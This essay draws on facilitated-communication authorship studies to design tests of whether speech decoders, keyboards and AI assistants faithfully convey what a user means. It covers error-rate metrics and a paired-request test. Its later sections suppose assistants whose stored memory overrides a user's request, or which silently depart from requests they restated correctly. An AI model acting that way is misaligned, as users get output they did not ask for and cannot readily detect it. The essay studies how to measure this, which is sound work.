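When the user and facilitator saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were the facilitator's. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article from a website that campaigns against the method, reports that in 180 trials, judges found no answer that clearly named a picture only the user had seen. The users typed many answers, but some were unintelligible and others were correctly spelled words for things that were not in their picture.

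The facilitators believed in the method and had not set out to deceive anyone, and the researchers expected the study to support it. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) followed 21 people through 20 hours of training. Some facilitators in that study also reported new abilities during the sessions, but none of the participants showed unexpected literacy when a screen kept the facilitator from seeing or hearing the questions.

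*Controlled Studies*, from the same campaign website, summarises dozens of similar experiments. In Shane and Kearns's 1994 study of one pair, every answer was right when the facilitator had the same information as the user, and none was right when she didn't. In Cabay's study from the same year, accuracy was 95% when the facilitators knew the item and 19% when they didn't. Even then, they knew which items might come up, so they could guess some correctly, as a decoder with a short vocabulary can. A few studies found possible signs of authorship by one or more users but could not rule out other explanations.

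*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review, used only experimental data to decide who wrote the messages. It found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, looked for later studies and found no new experiments on authorship. They excluded evidence from the messages because judging an author's abilities from a text assumes that the researcher already knows who wrote it.

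That exclusion also matters for AI. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) describe an early study that accepted messages as genuine partly because they contained unusual phrases and distinctive typing errors. A facilitator could have produced these, and so could a language model that had learned a user's style.

### Objections to the test

In newer methods, the facilitator, often a parent, holds up a letter board and gives prompts without touching the person. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Howard and colleagues, 2026) found no study of these methods that met its standard for a test of authorship. Whether the person writes the messages is therefore still an open question, though the similarity to the older method is a good reason to doubt it.

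Advocates told The Transmitter, in *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, that message-passing tests are unethical and make people anxious and therefore more likely to fail. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal, who studies letter boards, argues that the review should have included other evidence, such as where users look as they spell. His laboratory's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* adds that such tests may not suit nonspeaking autistic people.

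Anxiety could explain a wrong answer or no answer, but not why the answers matched the picture that only the facilitator had seen. According to *Controlled Studies*, researchers in a 1995 experiment stopped sessions when users seemed anxious and concluded that anxiety did not account for the failures. In a 1996 case study, a person could not pass a message through a facilitator who didn't already know it, but could do so with 100% accuracy by exchanging pictures. This shows that the person understood the task and was willing to do it. Any message-passing test should include an easier way to communicate, so that researchers can check whether the person understands the task and is willing to do it.

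### Message passing with a decoder or an assistant

Speech implants pass a basic test of faithfulness when a participant copies a sentence from a screen and the decoder reproduces it without access to that screen. Teacher forcing breaks the test's blinding because it gives the decoder the correct preceding words, like a facilitator in a facilitated communication test who has glimpsed the picture the person is asked to name.

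The version with different pictures is a better test of overwriting. Researchers could give the woman's language model ten minutes of conversation about swimming, then privately cue her to say "Take me to the wake". If the output is "wake", the word came from her, and if it is "lake", it probably came from the context. Cueing her to say "lake" would reveal little, because the context would lead to the same output.

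Researchers can also test whether an assistant's stored memory overrides a user's request, as a facilitator might. For example, the memory could say that a user always wants short emails, and the researcher could have the user ask for a long one. If the draft is short, the memory may have outweighed the request. Repeating the test with the memory switched off would check whether the assistant writes short emails for everyone.

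A decoder's output normally depends on both the person and the prior, so measuring how often each prevails is more useful than giving a single verdict on who the author is. Passing the test shows that the person can get this kind of message through under these conditions, but it doesn't prove that she wrote every later message.

### Corrected and uncorrected errors

Error rates based on the final text hide the work that went into fixing it. A typist who makes 50 mistakes and deletes them all gets the same score as one who makes none. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2003), in *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, solved this by sorting keystrokes into four groups:

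- C: correct characters in the final text
- IF: incorrect characters that the user fixed
- INF: incorrect characters that the user did not fix, including missing letters
- F: the keystrokes used for fixing, such as backspace

They then define two error rates, which add up to a total error rate:

corrected error rate = IF ÷ (C + INF + IF)

uncorrected error rate = INF ÷ (C + INF + IF)

In their worked example, a person types 14 correct characters, deletes one wrong letter with one backspace, and leaves one extra letter and one missing letter. The corrected error rate is 1/17 (5.9%) and the uncorrected rate is 2/17 (11.8%), for a total of 17.6%. If the person had also deleted the extra letter, the total would have stayed the same, but more of it would have counted as corrected.

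The same counts give the share of errors a person fixes, IF ÷ (IF + INF), which is one third here. Soukoreff and MacKenzie call this "participant conscientiousness". They also divide IF by F to measure how efficient the corrections were. A backspace that removes one wrong letter scores 1, while selecting and deleting a whole line with a few keystrokes scores much higher.

These formulas can mislead when software chooses the words. Suppose a keyboard writes "take me to the lake" and the user deletes the four letters of "lake" and types "wake". All four deleted letters count as IF, although only one was wrong, so the corrected error rate is 4/23, or 17%. If the user had left the mistake alone, the uncorrected error rate would have been 1/19, or 5%. The total error rate is therefore higher when the user fixes the message. Counting words instead of letters largely avoids this, giving 1/6 if the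 user fixes the mistake and 1/5 if not.

A paper from Wobbrock's group at the University of Washington points out that treating typing as a single stream of characters can't accommodate many features of modern keyboards. It proposes saving a snapshot of the whole text after each input. This would also suit speech implants, where a decoder may rewrite a sentence while the person is still trying to say it.

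For an assistant, the unit counted could be a requirement. If the final version of a report meets nine of ten requirements, two of them only after the user complained, then C is 9, IF is 2 and INF is 1. The corrected error rate is 2/12, or 17%, and the uncorrected rate is 1/12, or 8%.

### Success, effort and missing options

Correction success is the share of attempts that end with the intended message. Effort is the time or number of actions an attempt takes, and it should be measured for abandoned attempts too. Both matter because the version of Harrell's correction screen with the highest success rate also took the longest per attempt.

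Researchers should also record whether the system offered the intended option. Here are invented results for two keyboards whose users each tried to fix 100 wrong words.

| | Keyboard A | Keyboard B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended word was on the list | 90 | 50 |
| User chose it from the list | 50 | 48 |
| User typed it instead | 10 | 12 |
| Total fixed | 60 | 60 |

Keyboards A and B both have a success rate of 60%, but they need different improvements. Keyboard A usually offers the right word, so its designers should find out why people overlook it. Keyboard B often doesn't offer the right word, which a clearer layout won't fix.

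Assistants can fail in the same way when they ask a question. If the woman complains about the condolence note and the assistant asks, "Would you like it shorter or more formal?", neither option deals with the phrase she wanted to avoid. A test should therefore record both whether the assistant asked and whether the options it offered included what the user meant.

### Why few corrections can be a bad sign

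A user may make few corrections because the system makes few errors, because she is too tired to fix its errors, or because she doesn't notice them. Three hypothetical users could each correct only five of 100 messages for these three different reasons.

| | Errors | Errors noticed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good decoding | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fatigue | 20 | 18 | 5 | 15 |
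| Unnoticed errors | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A company that looked only at corrections would rate the three systems equally. A button for "wrong, but not worth fixing" would identify the tired user, and Harrell's rating for mostly correct sentences does something similar. The button wouldn't help the third person, who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

To estimate how many errors people miss, researchers could plant some in the AI's output, with the participants' consent. If someone catches 8 of 10 planted errors and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 10. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Random misspellings would be too easy, so the planted errors should be fluent and plausible.

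Laboratory tests can also make people look more alert than they would be at home. Soukoreff and MacKenzie designed an experiment to compare typing with the target sentence visible and typing after it had disappeared. They expected a visible sentence to reduce errors, because people can check their text against it. Hiding the sentence is closer to everyday use, where people have no written copy to check against.

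### A paired-request test for assistants

Researchers could test an assistant by combining several of these methods. They would write 100 clear but unusual requests and run each one in two separate conversations. The assistant would restate what the user wants in one conversation and carry out the request in the other. People would then check the results as if the requests were their own. The following figures are invented.

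| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Restated correctly and carried out as stated | 74 |
| Restated correctly but not carried out as stated (regression) | 18 |
| Restated incorrectly (misreading) | 8 |

The assistant restated 92 requests correctly and then departed from 18 of them, a regression rate of 20%. With only 92 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. Users caught 6 of the 18 regressions. Evaluators need to count separately how many of the 8 misreadings users caught.

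Some of those 18 failures may not be caused by the requests being unusual, because an assistant can understand a task and still do it badly. Each request should have an ordinary partner that is equally difficult and differs in one detail. The partner of "Don't say I'm sorry for their loss" might be "Don't mention the weather", which forbids something few condolence notes contain. If the assistant restated 97 of the partners correctly and failed to carry out only 3 of those 97, most of the 18 failures would probably be due to the unusual detail.

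Restating a request is an imperfect substitute for decoding from the evidence alone, because the same network does it with the same prior. Repeating words is also easier than acting on them, so an assistant might copy "permanently infertile" without considering what it means for the number of rabbits. Restating the request could also draw the assistant's attention to a detail it would otherwise neglect, so the two runs need separate conversations. The 18 cases are therefore regressions only in a looser sense than a decoder's regressions.

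Researchers should also count departures that the assistant announces separately from silent ones, which are harder for users to catch.

### What counts as the true intention?

All these measures compare an output with what the person meant, which researchers can't observe directly. They use a substitute instead, and the best one available depends on the setting.

Tests of speech implants and keyboards usually ask the participant to copy a cued sentence. *Measures of Text Entry Performance* explains that researchers generally prefer copying to composing in laboratory tests, because composing includes thinking time and other things that are hard to measure. With copying, researchers know the intended words exactly, unless the participant misreads the cue or attempts something else. But the words are someone else's, and usually ordinary, so the test leaves out the half-formed intentions and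 odd requests that make decoding difficult. For private speech, Yang and colleagues note that researchers must also distinguish the content a person generates from the brain's response to the cue.

Before an assistant carries out a task, researchers can ask the person to write down the goal somewhere the assistant can't read it. The woman might write, "Get to the wake by three without my nephew having to miss work." This captures more than a cued sentence and protects against later changes in memory. But if she decides halfway through to send flowers instead, an assistant that helps her do so will look unfaithful. Writing the goal down may also make it firmer than it would have been, and she may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

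Researchers compare what people write with suggestions to what a control group writes without them, but this shows only an average difference and can't establish what one writer meant. Text written without help also isn't always closer to what a person wants to say. Someone who types with her eyes may write "lake no" because a full sentence would take minutes. If suggestions let her write "I don't want to go to the lake today", the longer version may be more faithful.

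In free conversation, researchers often have only the person's later endorsement, which is weak evidence if suggestions have changed her opinion. People can also be mistaken about where words came from. *Controlled Studies* describes a 2003 experiment by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow in which students acted as facilitators and tried to sense a partner's answers from muscle movements. Although the partner had not heard any of the questions, the students got easy ones right far more often than chance and gave their partner much of the credit.

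A user's endorsement is even weaker evidence when it passes through the system being tested. Before the picture experiment in New York, the users agreed to take part by typing with their facilitators' help. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee, because they did not yet know who was doing the typing. If a decoder asks the woman, "Did you mean the lake?", and its language model is biased towards "yes", it may decode her answer wrongly too, unless her answer bypasses that model.
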